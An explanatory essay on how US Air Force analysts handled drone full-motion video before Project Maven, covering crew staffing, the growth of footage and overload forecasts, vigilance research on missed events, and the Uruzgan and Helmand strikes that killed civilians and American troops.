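# Drone video overload and the origins of Project Maven

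## How drone video reaches an analyst

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up a programme, commonly called Project Maven, to sort its drone video with machine-learning software. By then the drones were recording far more footage than intelligence analysts could study. The main question is whether the software gave people back their oversight of the footage or moved part of their judgment into the software. Answering it requires knowing what people did with the video before the software was introduced.

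Much of the footage came from two Air Force aircraft, the Predator and the larger Reaper. Pilots fly them by remote control, often from another continent. Both can circle over one place for many hours and can carry missiles as well as cameras. In Iraq and Afghanistan, ground commanders wanted the cameras to spot people planting roadside bombs, learn the daily routine of a village and watch over troops under fire.

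The military calls the steps between the camera and the commander processing, exploitation and dissemination, or PED. Processing turns the raw collection into a form that people can use. In exploitation, analysts work out what the pictures show and put it into words. Dissemination delivers the result to whoever needs it. With live video, all of this can happen within seconds. *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012) describes how the Air Force did this work in about 2010. Lance Menthe and colleagues at the research organisation RAND wrote the study for the service after visiting its ground stations.

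### From the aircraft to the ground station

At that time, two people, very often at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, controlled what video a Predator recorded over Afghanistan. A pilot flew the aircraft, and a sensor operator pointed the camera where the "customer" wanted it. The customer was usually the commander of the ground unit that the drone was supporting. A separate team near the war zone handled take-off and landing, because those needed a pilot within line of sight.

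The camera covers very little ground at a time. Airmen compare the view to looking through a soda straw, and RAND puts it at tens or hundreds of square metres, perhaps a farm compound or a short stretch of road. The camera films in colour by day and in infrared by day or night, at 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour. Video at 24 frames a second or more counts as full-motion video (FMV), because that is roughly the slowest rate at which movement looks fluid. Wide-area sensors, which the Air Force began fitting to Reapers in 2011, cover whole square kilometres at once but at a lower frame rate.

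Because the camera's view is narrow, an analyst can examine only what the sensor operator pointed it at, and one camera can in practice serve only one ground unit at a time. Air Force planners therefore count coverage in combat air patrols rather than in aircraft or hours. A combat air patrol is the capacity to keep one drone over an area around the clock, which commonly takes four aircraft.

Near its base, a drone sends video over a direct radio link. Laser Focus World's *Watching from above* gives that link a range of up to 100 miles, while Air & Space magazine's *The Intel Net* puts it at 150. Beyond the horizon, the drone switches to a satellite. The signal then travels over more satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables and, seconds after leaving the drone, reaches the Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS), a network of ground stations where analysts handle most of the Air Force's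 drone video.

The network is older than the drone wars. The retired Air Force colonel Kemp (2018) recounts in *Rethinking the Information Paradigm* that it grew out of stations that received data from the U-2 spy plane. By the late 1990s, a relay near the battlefield could pass that data to analysts in the United States, who no longer had to deploy to the war zone. The analysts already worked with video, and demand for it climbed quickly after September 2001.

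In 2016, a reporter for Air & Space magazine toured the station at Langley, Virginia. About 50 people in an operations centre routed incoming data to the right room. In a windowless building across the base, about 70 enlisted analysts, who looked to be between 18 and 25, sat in semicircular pods of six. The network then had 27 sites and nearly 6,000 uniformed staff. Its managers could immediately move a feed to another site if, for example, a tornado threatened the station in Kansas.

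### The crew at the screens

Around 2010 the Air Force assigned a separate crew of analysts to each drone, which had one camera. In the minimum crew RAND describes, one imagery analyst watched the feed continuously, which was called keeping "eyes on". Another crew member communicated with the pilot, the sensor operator and the ground unit, nearly always by typed chat. A supervisor oversaw both and reported to a mission operations commander, who ran the whole floor. Larger crews had more analysts and an editor who wrote up the reports.

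Watching the video and typing are separate jobs because an analyst can't watch the video while reading a chat window. RAND found that analysts commonly had a dozen chat rooms open at once. A colleague could also check what the watcher thought he saw. At the Kansas station, the crew used a household TiVo recorder to replay the feed on a large wall 20 to 30 seconds late, so that when one analyst called out a possible incident, another could look at it again.

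The official standard for such a crew was seven people, with the extra members mostly analysts. More typically, three or four people were on shift, especially at the larger stations. Some supervisors covered several feeds, and at a station in Indiana a single mission operations commander oversaw four video missions. Many in the Air Force still defended the seven-person standard, arguing that it left extra people for busy days.

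Behind those few seats stood a lot of people. RAND's count for one combat air patrol comes to as many as 192 airmen:

| Task | People |
|---|---|
| Flying the drone and directing its camera, with maintenance and administration | 49 |
| Launching, recovering and maintaining the aircraft in the war zone | 59 |
| PED | 84 |
| *of whom video analysts* | *30* |

The other 54 people in PED worked on intercepted signals, maintained equipment or did support jobs. All these figures are maximums that allow for every shift, leave and illness, and stations with several crews could share some staff. Thirty analysts for seven official seats is a little over four per seat, about enough to staff each seat day and night. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) gives a somewhat lower Air Force estimate of about 168 people to keep one Predator in the air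 for 24 hours.

Air Force Special Operations Command told the Los Angeles Times that it employed 165 civilians to analyse video and other intelligence. The airmen who worked as analysts had mostly trained for a different job. In *Flexibility Versus Expertise*, Major Jennifer Hollock (2017) described the training of an imagery analyst bound for video: almost 23 weeks of technical training, three weeks on the ground system, up to three months of further qualification built around still images, and finally a video certification of four to six weeks. New analysts earned that certification almost entirely on the watch floor, during real missions, with an instructor beside them.

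Although Hollock was arguing for a separate video speciality, the timetable is based on the Air Force's own training documents. The basic skill of recognising vehicles, equipment and people carries over from photographs to video, but the pace is different. An analyst of stills receives one image at a time and can look up the history of the place. A video analyst may see nothing happen for an entire shift, or may have to follow a fleeing car or tell a pilot who is about to fire that there are civilians nearby. Analysts had to requalify on stills every 18 months even after moving to video full time.

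The Air Force has since abandoned the one-crew-per-aircraft model. In 2019 it began moving analysts into "analysis and exploitation teams", which start from an intelligence problem and use whatever sources are relevant to it. Second Lieutenant DeLauna Carriere, in *AF DCGS AET shift provides tailored analysis to Air Components*, reports that the change was complete in 2025, and Air Combat Command's fact sheet *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025) also describes the stations in terms of these teams. An officer told Carriere that under the old system, an analyst could see the answer in an open source but still had to report only what the Reaper's data showed. Both accounts come from the Air Force, and neither includes a measure of whether the analysis improved.

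### From the chat room to the commander

Analysts have to send their observations back across the world before anyone can act on them. The drone crew and the ground unit talk by radio, and around 2010 the analysts generally could not hear them, though the Air Force was experimenting with letting them listen. The analysts depended on somebody copying the conversation into the chat, which did not always happen. RAND also noted that typed words lose the emotion of speech, so a crew in the United States could miss how intense the situation on the ground had become.

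A February 2010 strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, shows the full chain. A Predator followed three vehicles approaching a small group of American soldiers. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, one video analyst at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched the screen while another typed their conclusions. Two "screeners" passed these on by chat to a mission intelligence coordinator in Nevada, who sat with the drone crew. The pilot then relayed the information to the Army unit in Afghanistan.

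The chief screener was a civilian employee of the contractor SAIC. According to a Los Angeles Times reconstruction, her messages described "military aged males" with "possible weapons". She also reported children, then changed that to "adolescents" after judging them to be between 7 and 13 years old. At one point she reported that the vehicles had turned away from the soldiers. The drone crew believed the convoy held insurgents. An Army captain, relying partly on her analysis, ordered an airstrike that killed at least 15 Afghans. The people in the convoy turned out to be civilians. She could not communicate directly with the captain and was surprised to learn of the attack.

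Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that the pilot and the captain disregarded analysts who had seen children. The screener's own testimony describes a weaker warning, a report that she herself revised. The general who investigated the strike found nothing in the screeners' conduct that had harmed the decision.

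In April 2011, an analyst's doubts about a target never reached the drone pilot who fired on it. Marines in Helmand province had come under fire, and a Predator's camera showed three figures shooting from a poppy field. The analyst, in Indiana, typed that they were "friendlies", then quickly withdrew that and wrote that he couldn't tell who they were. He was still sure they were firing away from the Marines on the road. His messages went to a mission intelligence coordinator and a trainee in California, who thought he had the direction backwards. The trainee asked him to double-check and passed nothing on to the drone crew. The analyst had no access to the radio traffic and did not know that a strike was imminent. Marines at a base 12 miles away authorised the pilot to fire eight minutes after he reported the muzzle flashes, and the missile killed a Marine and a Navy medic.

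The battalion in charge had recently changed its procedures to stop analysts' comments from delaying strikes. The official investigation concluded that the analysts should have pressed their concerns harder. The analysts replied that they were trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or evidence of a possible war crime. Every extra person in the chain can slow help for soldiers under fire. But human oversight requires someone who sees the relevant evidence, has time to judge it and can change or stop what follows. The analyst in Indiana met at most the first of these conditions.

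### Live watching and later review

The work described so far is live watching, in which analysts view a feed as it arrives to support a mission under way. In later review, they go back to stored footage. An analyst might rewind footage of a roadside bomb site to find out who dug the hole, or compare a month of morning footage from the same crossroads.

The distinction was familiar well before the drone fleet grew. Stephen W. Long presented it in a briefing for the National Motion Imagery Program's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Conference* (1999). The National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) had asked specialists from nearly 20 imagery organisations how people extract information from video, and they had identified two separate processes. In real-time work, an analyst views chosen targets or searches freely and, immediately or within seconds, extracts whatever meets set criteria. Follow-on exploitation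 comes later and can include every stage of traditional image analysis.

In *Motion Imagery Has Significant Post-Real-Time Value*, a slide from the same briefing, Long cited recent British studies in which live viewing had extracted only 30% of the available intelligence. The slide gives no reference for the studies and doesn't explain how the "available" intelligence was measured, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. It is plausible that live viewing misses a lot, though, because a live watcher is looking for what matters to the mission that day and can't know which parked car will matter next month.

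Around 2010 the Air Force did almost all of its video work live. RAND reported that crews still watched every feed as it came in, but it expected growing collection to make that impossible. Sifting and connecting older footage, over weeks or months, was not the ground stations' main mission. Others could not easily do this work either, because the stations generally shared written reports outside the network, not the video. Such reports mostly cover things that happened or that somebody expected to happen, so an analyst who wanted to learn from an absence, such as a market that stayed empty, needed the recording.

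In *A Commonsense Approach to Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Operations* (2016), William Giannetti, a part-time mission operations commander, compared the system to an assembly line that rewarded the number of products over their effect on decisions. By then, the Air Force was archiving about 402,000 hours of video a year, according to Air & Space magazine. Someone had probably watched most of that video once, for a particular mission. Anything that person did not report stayed in the archive until another analyst had both a reason and the time to look.

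## Why footage outgrew the analysts

When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Air Force kept a single Predator patrol going there. By 2010 it had more than 40 patrols of Predators and Reapers running around the clock and planned to have 65 by 2013, according to *ISR Revolution* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the service. The Air Force had originally planned to level off at 50, according to RAND, but a Pentagon review of defence strategy raised the target. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015), reprinted by Truthout, reports five patrols in 2004 and 65 in 2014.

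Commanders in the field drove this growth, and they always wanted more. In 2010 General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an intelligence conference that the commander in Afghanistan was sending him "love notes" about an 800 percent shortfall in surveillance (The Washington Times, 2010). Even a search for one person could require a great deal of video. Finding Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, whom an American air strike killed in 2006, took about 6,000 hours of it, according to *US Air Force and ESPN team up to analyze drone footage* (2012). *The Big Data Imperative*, by Air Force officers Hamilton and Kreuzer (2018), gives a much lower figure for the same operation, a little over 600 hours of intelligence work. The two may be counting different things, but even the lower figure equals 25 days of continuous work to support a few minutes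 of flying.

Drones sent the Air Force 4,806 hours of video in 2001 and 327,384 hours in 2011, about 68 times as much. USA Today published those numbers in December 2012, and KPBS's *ESPN Helps U.S. Military Analyze Drone Video* (2012) repeats the 2011 figure. The New York Times put the 2009 total from Iraq and Afghanistan at about 24 years of video, or some 210,000 hours.

Flight hours give a rough check on the amount of footage, since a drone on patrol films for most of its time in the air. Predators flew 4,380 hours in 2001 and 63,186 in 2007, according to Air Combat Command figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Some Staggering Data*. Predators and Reapers together took 16 years to fly their first million hours and two and a half to fly the next million, which they reached in October 2013, according to the National Guard's *Remote Piloted Aircraft garner 2 million hours* (2013). The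 second million works out to 400,000 hours a year, or an average of about 46 aircraft in the air at any moment. When the Predator fleet alone passed half a million hours, a general quoted by the National Guard said it was flying more than 19,000 hours a month. That is about 228,000 hours, or 26 years, of flying each year, which is close to the newspaper's figure of 24 years. RAND used a lower figure for the two wars, "more than 10,000 hours" of video a month, so the exact totals are uncertain.

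The figures for later years come from two sources. Air Force officials quoted by Defense One (2014) said the wing running the ground stations processed 460,000 hours of video in 2013, and Air & Space magazine gave a count of what the service was archiving by 2016. The last two columns of the table are calculated using 8,760 hours in a year and an assumed 1,800 working hours per analyst.

| Year | Hours of video | Cameras running all year | People needed to keep one pair of eyes on each |
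|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,806 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2009 | about 210,000 | 24 | 117 |
| 2011 | 327,384 | 37 | 182 |
| 2013 | 460,000 | 53 | 256 |
| about 2016 | 402,000 | 46 | 223 |

### How many people a feed needs

The load on the ground stations is the number of feeds multiplied by the people each feed needs, and each feed always needed more than one person. The figures in the last column are surprisingly small, and the active-duty Air Force, which had about 332,000 people in 2011, could certainly have found 182 to watch screens if one person per feed had been enough.

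The figure of 182 people for 2011 assumes one watcher per feed, who couldn't take a break without cover. A civilian analyst told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he worked 12-hour shifts and had to persuade a colleague to watch his screen when he needed the bathroom. With the usual crew of three or four on shift, the total rises to about 640, and with the official seven it rises to about 1,270. The Air Force's planning figure of 30 video analysts per patrol gives about 1,120. Cartwright used a lower figure of 19 analysts for one Predator. Including the people who handled intercepted signals, maintenance and support, the Air Force estimated that about 4,750 people worked on PED for its drones in fiscal 2011.

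Rewatching footage adds to the load. Colonel Jeffrey Kruse told USA Today that he wanted, for example, to search the archive for how many times a certain vehicle had appeared in a certain area over the last 30 days. If one camera had filmed that area continuously, an analyst would have 720 hours of video to check. At normal speed, 40 hours a week, that would take 18 weeks. The analyst could skip through the video but might miss the vehicle. A different question about the same month might mean starting again.

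Demand for such comparisons over time was also growing. According to *Some Staggering Data*, airborne sensors monitored 60 targets in 2001 and 70,542 in 2007 for changes such as fresh marks in a road, which might mean a buried bomb. Not all of that was video work, but the increase shows how far the job had moved beyond telling a commander what was on the screen.

The amount of live watching depends on how many cameras are flying on a given day, so it would fall by half if the Air Force grounded half the fleet. The archive, however, keeps growing unless someone deletes footage.

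### Cameras with many views

Until 2011, adding a view meant adding a patrol. New wide-area sensors let commanders watching different places, such as a compound and a bridge, share one aircraft. Gorgon Stare, the first of these sensors fitted to the Reaper drone, filmed several square kilometres at two frames a second. The system could cut ten or more separate video windows from that picture, each covering about as much ground as an ordinary drone camera. ARGUS, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was to follow, with a 1.8-gigapixel camera that could cover more than 100 square kilometres and might supply 65 windows.

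New sensors might multiply the analysts' workload many times over while hardly changing the pilots'. RAND's chart, which uses Air Force data, shows the number of views rising from fewer than 60 at the start of the decade to nearly 4,000 by 2015. In a deliberately naive calculation, RAND multiplied 3,900 views by the standard 30 analysts per view and got 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force. The 3,900 figure assumes that all 60 patrols would carry an ARGUS, which was ambitious because the sensor had not yet entered service.

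RAND called the result a "fictitious 'scare number'" and listed ways to bring it down. Assuming the minimum crews that stations actually used would roughly halve it, to about 58,000. Supervisors could each cover several crews. Merging the analysts' jobs would lower the number further, though RAND warned that the quality of the work might suffer. RAND also hoped that software would one day monitor the less urgent views and alert an analyst when something happened.

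The bigger weakness is the assumption that a window cut from a wide picture needs the same crew as a camera following a target for troops on the ground. RAND raised this question but left it open because the Air Force had not decided how to staff the windows. Thirty analysts per patrol makes sense when a ground unit is asking questions and may come under fire at any moment, but if nobody has asked about a street, its window can probably go unwatched until somebody does. The full picture needed too much bandwidth to send live to the ground stations and was too large for one screen at full resolution, so the plan was to send only the windows and place some analysts near the war zone.

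In 2010, Cartwright gave a similar number, saying that one Predator with next-generation sensors would need 2,000 analysts. He didn't explain the figure, but he was probably doing the same multiplication, since 65 windows at 30 analysts each comes to 1,950.

### What became of the forecast

The best-known warning of the period came from Lieutenant General David Deptula, then in charge of Air Force intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. He said the service would soon find itself "swimming in sensors and drowning in data", a remark that Nextgov's *Sensory overload* (2010) credits to National Defense magazine. "We're drowning in data," he told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in 2015, after he had retired.

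Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) printed the warning beside RAND's two growth charts and judged that it was coming true. The charts were weak support for that judgment. Their data came from the Air Force's drone task force and from Deptula, who had requested the RAND study, and much of the steep rise they showed was still a projection.

Officials meanwhile repeated versions of the 117,000 figure without its caveat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Focusing ISR* (2013) reported that Deptula's successor, Lieutenant General Larry James, said that year that the ground stations had roughly 6,000 analysts and would need over 100,000 by about 2015. "Obviously, we're not going to do that because we don't have those people," he said. An unnamed official in the same article gave RAND's number as 110,000. In the magazine's *Let the Machine do It*, James credited the 100,000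 figure to a RAND study and put the date at 2016. These figures all come from one calculation, so they don't corroborate one another.

James's comparison is also uneven. His figure of 6,000 covers the whole network, including people who worked on signals and still images, while RAND's 117,000 covers video alone. Around 2011 there were fewer than 60 views, which at RAND's ratio of 30 analysts per view needed at most 1,800 video analysts. Compared with that number, the naive forecast was even more extreme than James suggested.

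Another commander, using a broader measure, came to a far more modest conclusion. U.S. Strategic Command's *2011 GEOINT Symposium Speech* (2011) reported that the military was collecting over 1,500 percent more data than five years earlier, while its capacity for PED had grown by about 30 percent. If those figures are taken at face value, each unit of capacity faced about 12 times as much data. Yet the commander estimated that the military needed about twice as many analysts, and called even that increase unrealistic.

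Part of the confusion comes from measuring video in bytes. James said that Gorgon Stare and another wide-area system, Blue Devil, generated 53 terabytes a day, the equivalent of "12 years of video", or about 105,000 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the magazine's *Insatiable Desire for ISR* reports that the same general put the service's full-motion video at more than a thousand hours a day. The 12-year figure converts very large images into an equivalent amount of ordinary video, which is useful for planning storage but much less useful for deciding how many analysts to hire. Defense One gives the daily intake of the ground-station wing as about 20 terabytes, well under half of what James attributed to the two wide-area systems. The difference would make sense if much of the wide-area imagery never reached the stations.

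Patrols reached 65. In 2015 the Air Force briefly cut them to 60 to relieve its crews and analysts, and Hamilton and Kreuzer report that it then had to bring in contractors to meet demand. Recorded video rose by about 40 percent between 2011 and 2013, if the two counts are comparable, but the archive figure for 2016 is lower. The 2011 total was about 37 years' worth of footage, up from 24 years' worth in 2009. That was far short of the thirtyfold increase that a 2010 article predicted and the ACLU's *Report Details Government's Ability to Analyze Massive Aerial Surveillance Video Streams* repeated.

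The thousands of extra views didn't arrive on schedule either. In 2013 Gorgon Stare was flying on only a few Reapers, and the Air Force had put some of the program's funding on hold. The Air Force also didn't hire close to 100,000 analysts. Defense One reported just over 6,000 airmen in the ground-station wing in late 2014, about as many as James had counted the year before, and Air & Space magazine's figure for 2016 was slightly lower.

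Staffing problems can worsen even when headcount stays flat. Hamilton and Kreuzer write that until 2015, heavy workloads drove out imagery analysts faster than the Air Force could train replacements. Later measures to shorten their hours also reduced how much work the stations could do. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, the Air Force's intelligence chief, called his airmen "extremely stressed" at a conference covered by Trajectory Magazine's *Joint PED Panel Discusses Challenges* (2016), and asked industry for technology that would let fewer people do the same work. The overload came from a tired workforce trying to keep up with some 50 feeds and had little to do with the 4,000 views in the projections.

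### What the backlog was

Most of the Air Force's ordinary full-motion drone video was probably watched, even though drones are commonly said to have recorded more than anyone could look at. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes the problem behind Project Maven as video arriving faster than analysts could possibly process it. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, wrote that the people operating such systems "can't possibly analyze all that footage". Reason's *U.S. Can't Process All the Drone Data It Collects* reports a complaint from the Air Force secretary, Michael Donley, that getting through the imagery would take "years".

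RAND's finding that crews watched every feed live is fairly strong evidence, because its researchers were arguing that the practice couldn't last. It was still going several years later. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force analysts in heat of battle* (2015) describes several dozen analysts studying video as it came in from Iraq and Syria. One team spent four hours on a firefight south of Mosul. Major General John Shanahan, who would later run Project Maven, said in 2013 that his people had exploited "every second of every video". He said this in a press release celebrating two million flight hours, so he may have exaggerated, but the staffing figures make his claim believable. Watching the 2011 feeds with full crews took about 1,100 analysts, and the Air Force had more than four times that many people on PED for its drones, though many of them did other jobs.

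Some footage may have gone unwatched. The Associated Press (2013) put the wing's collection at 1,600 hours of video a day, while the 460,000 hours that it processed that year come to only 1,260 a day. The difference could be unwatched video, or it could be loose counting, since 1,600 hours is what 67 cameras would produce in a day, suspiciously close to the target of 65 patrols. It is also unclear how attentively anyone watched the video counted as "processed". But with wide-area imagery, nobody at the ground stations watched live what fell outside the chosen windows.

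The backlog was mostly footage that nobody had gone back to after watching it live. Hamilton and Kreuzer explain that analysts who exploit imagery normally write a summary, which other analysts can search. Footage without a summary cannot be found this way, so it stays in the archive. The two officers call this "dark data" and say that hours of drone video may go unanalysed for years. If a car passed through the edge of the frame while the crew was watching a doorway, there would be no record of it for anyone trying to answer Kruse's question, even though an analyst had been looking at the screen the whole time.

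It is unknown how much of the archive analysts did go back to. The phrase "as little as 5 percent" in RAND's *How Do We Deal with a Flood of Data?* (2014) is easy to misuse here, because it comes from a discussion of why the Navy struggled to benefit from its sensor data and isn't a measurement of Air Force drone video. Donley's "years" doesn't help much either, since one person would need 37 years without sleep to view the footage from 2011, but the 182 people in the table could do it in one year if they had no other work.

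Analysts assigned to live feeds could not review archived footage, and the live feeds always came first because soldiers might depend on them. Cartwright complained that an analyst "stares at Death TV for hours on end" waiting for a single target to move, and called it a waste of manpower. The problem continued after the years of fastest growth. *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (Menthe, Goldfeld et al., 2021) still found analysts too busy with routine tasks to get to larger strategic questions.

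Even with enough staff, the Air Force may not have had good reason to view the whole archive again. Noah Shachtman, a journalist and Brookings Institution fellow, told The Washington Times that 90 percent of such footage would be useless and that the trouble was not knowing which 10 percent would matter. His percentages are a guess, but if they are roughly right, hiring people to replay everything would have wasted most of their time, and analysts instead needed a way to find the small share worth replaying.

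## What human watchers miss

Analysts return to old footage hoping to find something the live crew overlooked or had no reason to report. How much a live crew overlooks also matters for judging sorting software, because a program that misses one vehicle in ten might still do better than a tired airman. Most of the evidence on how much people miss comes from other screen-watching jobs, and some of the oldest comes from British prisons.

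### One screen or sixteen

In the early 1970s, after a series of escapes from maximum-security wings, Britain's Home Office introduced closed-circuit cameras to watch prison grounds. A. H. Tickner, E. C. Poulton and colleagues tested how many screens a guard could watch at once, and published their results in 1972 and 1973. RAND reviewed the experiments when it considered whether the Air Force could use fewer analysts by giving each one several feeds.

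The participants watched staged footage of a prison. Most of it showed ordinary activity, such as prisoners doing maintenance work, but now and then a prisoner ran somewhere or paid too much attention to an outside wall. The researchers told participants about some, but not all, of the suspicious incidents to expect and asked them to press a button whenever they saw one.

| Screens watched at once | Suspicious incidents spotted |
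|---|---|
| 1 | all |
| 4 or 9 | 83–84% |
| 16 | 64% or less |

With one screen, each participant raised about five false alarms in an hour. With several screens, false alarms rose by 50 to 300 percent, and participants differed so much that the researchers did not rely on the average. Participants were more likely to miss brief incidents and those on the outer screens. They did no worse with nine screens than with four, a result the researchers did not explain.

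Performance also fell with time. In one part of the experiments, participants spotted 71 percent of incidents in the first hour and 62 percent in the second. Cutting the session to half an hour brought no measurable gain, so about an hour seemed the best length. In a 1996 survey that RAND also cites, operators of 20 British town-centre camera systems thought they could watch for 30 to 90 minutes at a time and preferred one to four screens.

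Tickner's team concluded that a person who must not miss anything should watch only one picture. The Air Force already worked this way, and RAND advised it to keep the rule for any feed that had to be watched live. But the perfect score on one screen is a best case, because the participants knew that something suspicious would happen and were watching a prison, where a running man is plainly out of place. A drone analyst may watch an Afghan village for a whole shift without knowing what would count as out of place there.

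### Rare events and wandering minds

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for occasional events "vigilance." The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because wartime radar operators were missing submarines. His participants watched a pointer tick around a blank clock face for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour.

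People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of search displays containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 percent to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of 40 percent or more among untrained searchers and up to 30 percent among radiologists. Its 95 percent figure for baggage screeners comes from undercover tests in which people were trying to get weapons past them, so rarity was only part of the difficulty.

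*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in vigilance experiments the event that people are watching for is over in a moment, whereas a radiologist can look at a scan for as long as necessary. Reviewing stored drone footage is more like reading a scan, because the analyst can pause it. Watching live footage probably combines two difficulties, since the event is rare and may be over before the analyst can look twice.

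One explanation for the misses is that people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation, mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either a tenth or half of the displays. After one in four searches, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. An analyst protecting soldiers has more reason to concentrate than a volunteer doing 1,420 letter searches for £12, so mind wandering may have a smaller effect on a watch floor. But if the finding holds there, having analysts watch for shorter periods should reduce misses more than improving the image quality.

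Researchers have found the problem hard to fix. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Adding a second searcher helped in one study but not in another.

Becker's team had more success with test targets. They added 50 extra displays that each contained a T to a long search, and showed the participants afterwards where it was. The participants then found more of the rare Ts in the real displays. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and improved most on the letter that appeared most often in the extra displays.

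Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. An Air Force version might insert staged clips of men burying a bomb. Judging by the letter experiments, analysts would get better at spotting men burying bombs but might get no better at spotting anything else.

### Tired analysts

Drone analysts worked much longer than an hour. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why America's drone warriors need a yellow Lab named Lily* described 12-hour shifts at Langley in 2014, and the colonel in charge wondered aloud whether the shifts were healthy. A crew can take turns at the screen, so each analyst may not watch for the full 12 hours, but someone is still watching near the end of the shift, often at night.

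In 2011, Air Force researchers surveyed 411 intelligence analysts at the ground stations and 200 airmen in support jobs at the same bases. *Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2012) reported that about a quarter of the analysts scored as emotionally exhausted, compared with 8 percent of the support airmen. Analysts were about twice as likely to be exhausted if they worked evening or night shifts rather than days, or if they worked 50 hours or more a week.

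Analysts most often blamed their stress on long hours and short staffing. Distressing footage seems to have mattered less, though those who had seen the most combat were also more exhausted. A later review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, likewise reports that shift work and long hours were more strongly linked to distress than combat seen on video.

The Christian Science Monitor reported above-average rates of post-traumatic stress among the Langley analysts, but in the 2011 survey only about 2 percent of analysts had high levels of symptoms, no more than in the other groups. The survey is better evidence because it used a standard questionnaire and a comparison group, while the newspaper gave no figures. The question is still open enough that Congress ordered a new study of drone crews and the intelligence staff who support them, according to SOAA's *Mental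 Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

By 2016 some stations had shortened their shifts from 12 hours to between eight and ten. Several analysts wrote in another survey that the change had improved their sleep. But *Reassessment of Self-Reported Behavioral Health Habits and Other Issues* (Prince, Goodman and colleagues, 2017) found that 63 percent of the active-duty analysts who answered had slept six hours or less before work, and 48 percent did not feel rested. The figures for non-intelligence staff at the same stations were 58 and 40 percent, so much of the problem wasn't specific to watching video. Only about a third of the active-duty staff took part.

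These surveys asked analysts how they felt and slept but didn't test what they missed, so the evidence linking fatigue to missed events still comes from the laboratory work.

### Seven minutes in Uruzgan

In the Uruzgan strike of 21 February 2010, the analysts watching the Predator's video did notice something important. The video showed three vehicles driving in the dark, with more than 30 civilians aboard. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes them as villagers, including men looking for work in Iran, students returning to university and families going to medical appointments. Some miles away, in the village of Khod, American special forces and Afghan troops were waiting for daylight to begin an operation.

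The American commander couldn't see the vehicles. Intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack, and the Afghan soldiers told the Americans that only insurgents would drive down from there at night with their lights on. An air controller with the ground force relayed information between the commander and the Predator's crew, who received the screeners' findings by chat.

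Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the US command in Afghanistan. The geographer Derek Gregory later used the investigation file to reconstruct the night almost minute by minute in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations. At 5:34 an AC-130 gunship helping to watch the vehicles left because it was low on fuel. By then the analysts' commander in Florida had begun doubling every position on the crew so that more people would watch the three vehicles and their dozens of passengers. The exchange that followed took about seven minutes.

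| Time | What the screeners reported | How the drone crew reacted | What the pilot told the air controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A possible weapon on a man in the pickup | Pilot and camera operator thought they had seen a rifle too | A possible rifle |
| 5:36–5:37 | At least one child near an SUV, helping to load it | Disbelief, then "maybe a teenager" | Nothing yet |
| 5:38 | Two children at the SUV | The coordinator said he hadn't seen two | A possible rifle and "two possible children" |
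| 5:40–5:41 | A man helping a child into the SUV | They thought they saw a scuffle in the pickup | Possible use of human shields |

The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report a rifle. He told McHale afterwards that when the crew was unsure of a screener's report, they passed it on as a "possible". That rule is reasonable, but the screeners had expressed no doubt about the children. No one asked the screeners about the pilot's report of human shields before it went out.

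The air controller acknowledged the report of two possible children. He replied that the commander wanted to keep watching, let the vehicles come closer and, once helicopters arrived, "take out the whole lot of them".

The commander then asked for aircraft as a precaution. The request reached the helicopter base as a report that troops were already in a fight, though no fight had started, and the crews rushed to take off. One of them radioed that they were responding to trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban. Meanwhile, the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, and the drone crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. When the screeners reported an adolescent, the camera operator answered that "teenagers can fight".

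The Predator tracked the vehicles for about three and a half hours but did not fire. The vehicles were seven miles from the ground commander when the helicopters attacked them with missiles and rockets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present.

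U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Stars and Stripes reported that the Afghan cabinet counted 27 dead, including four women and a child, while some later accounts give 15 or 16. The drone's video showed women and children at the scene, but the command posts didn't report the civilian casualties for about 12 hours. A surgeon treating survivors finally reported them.

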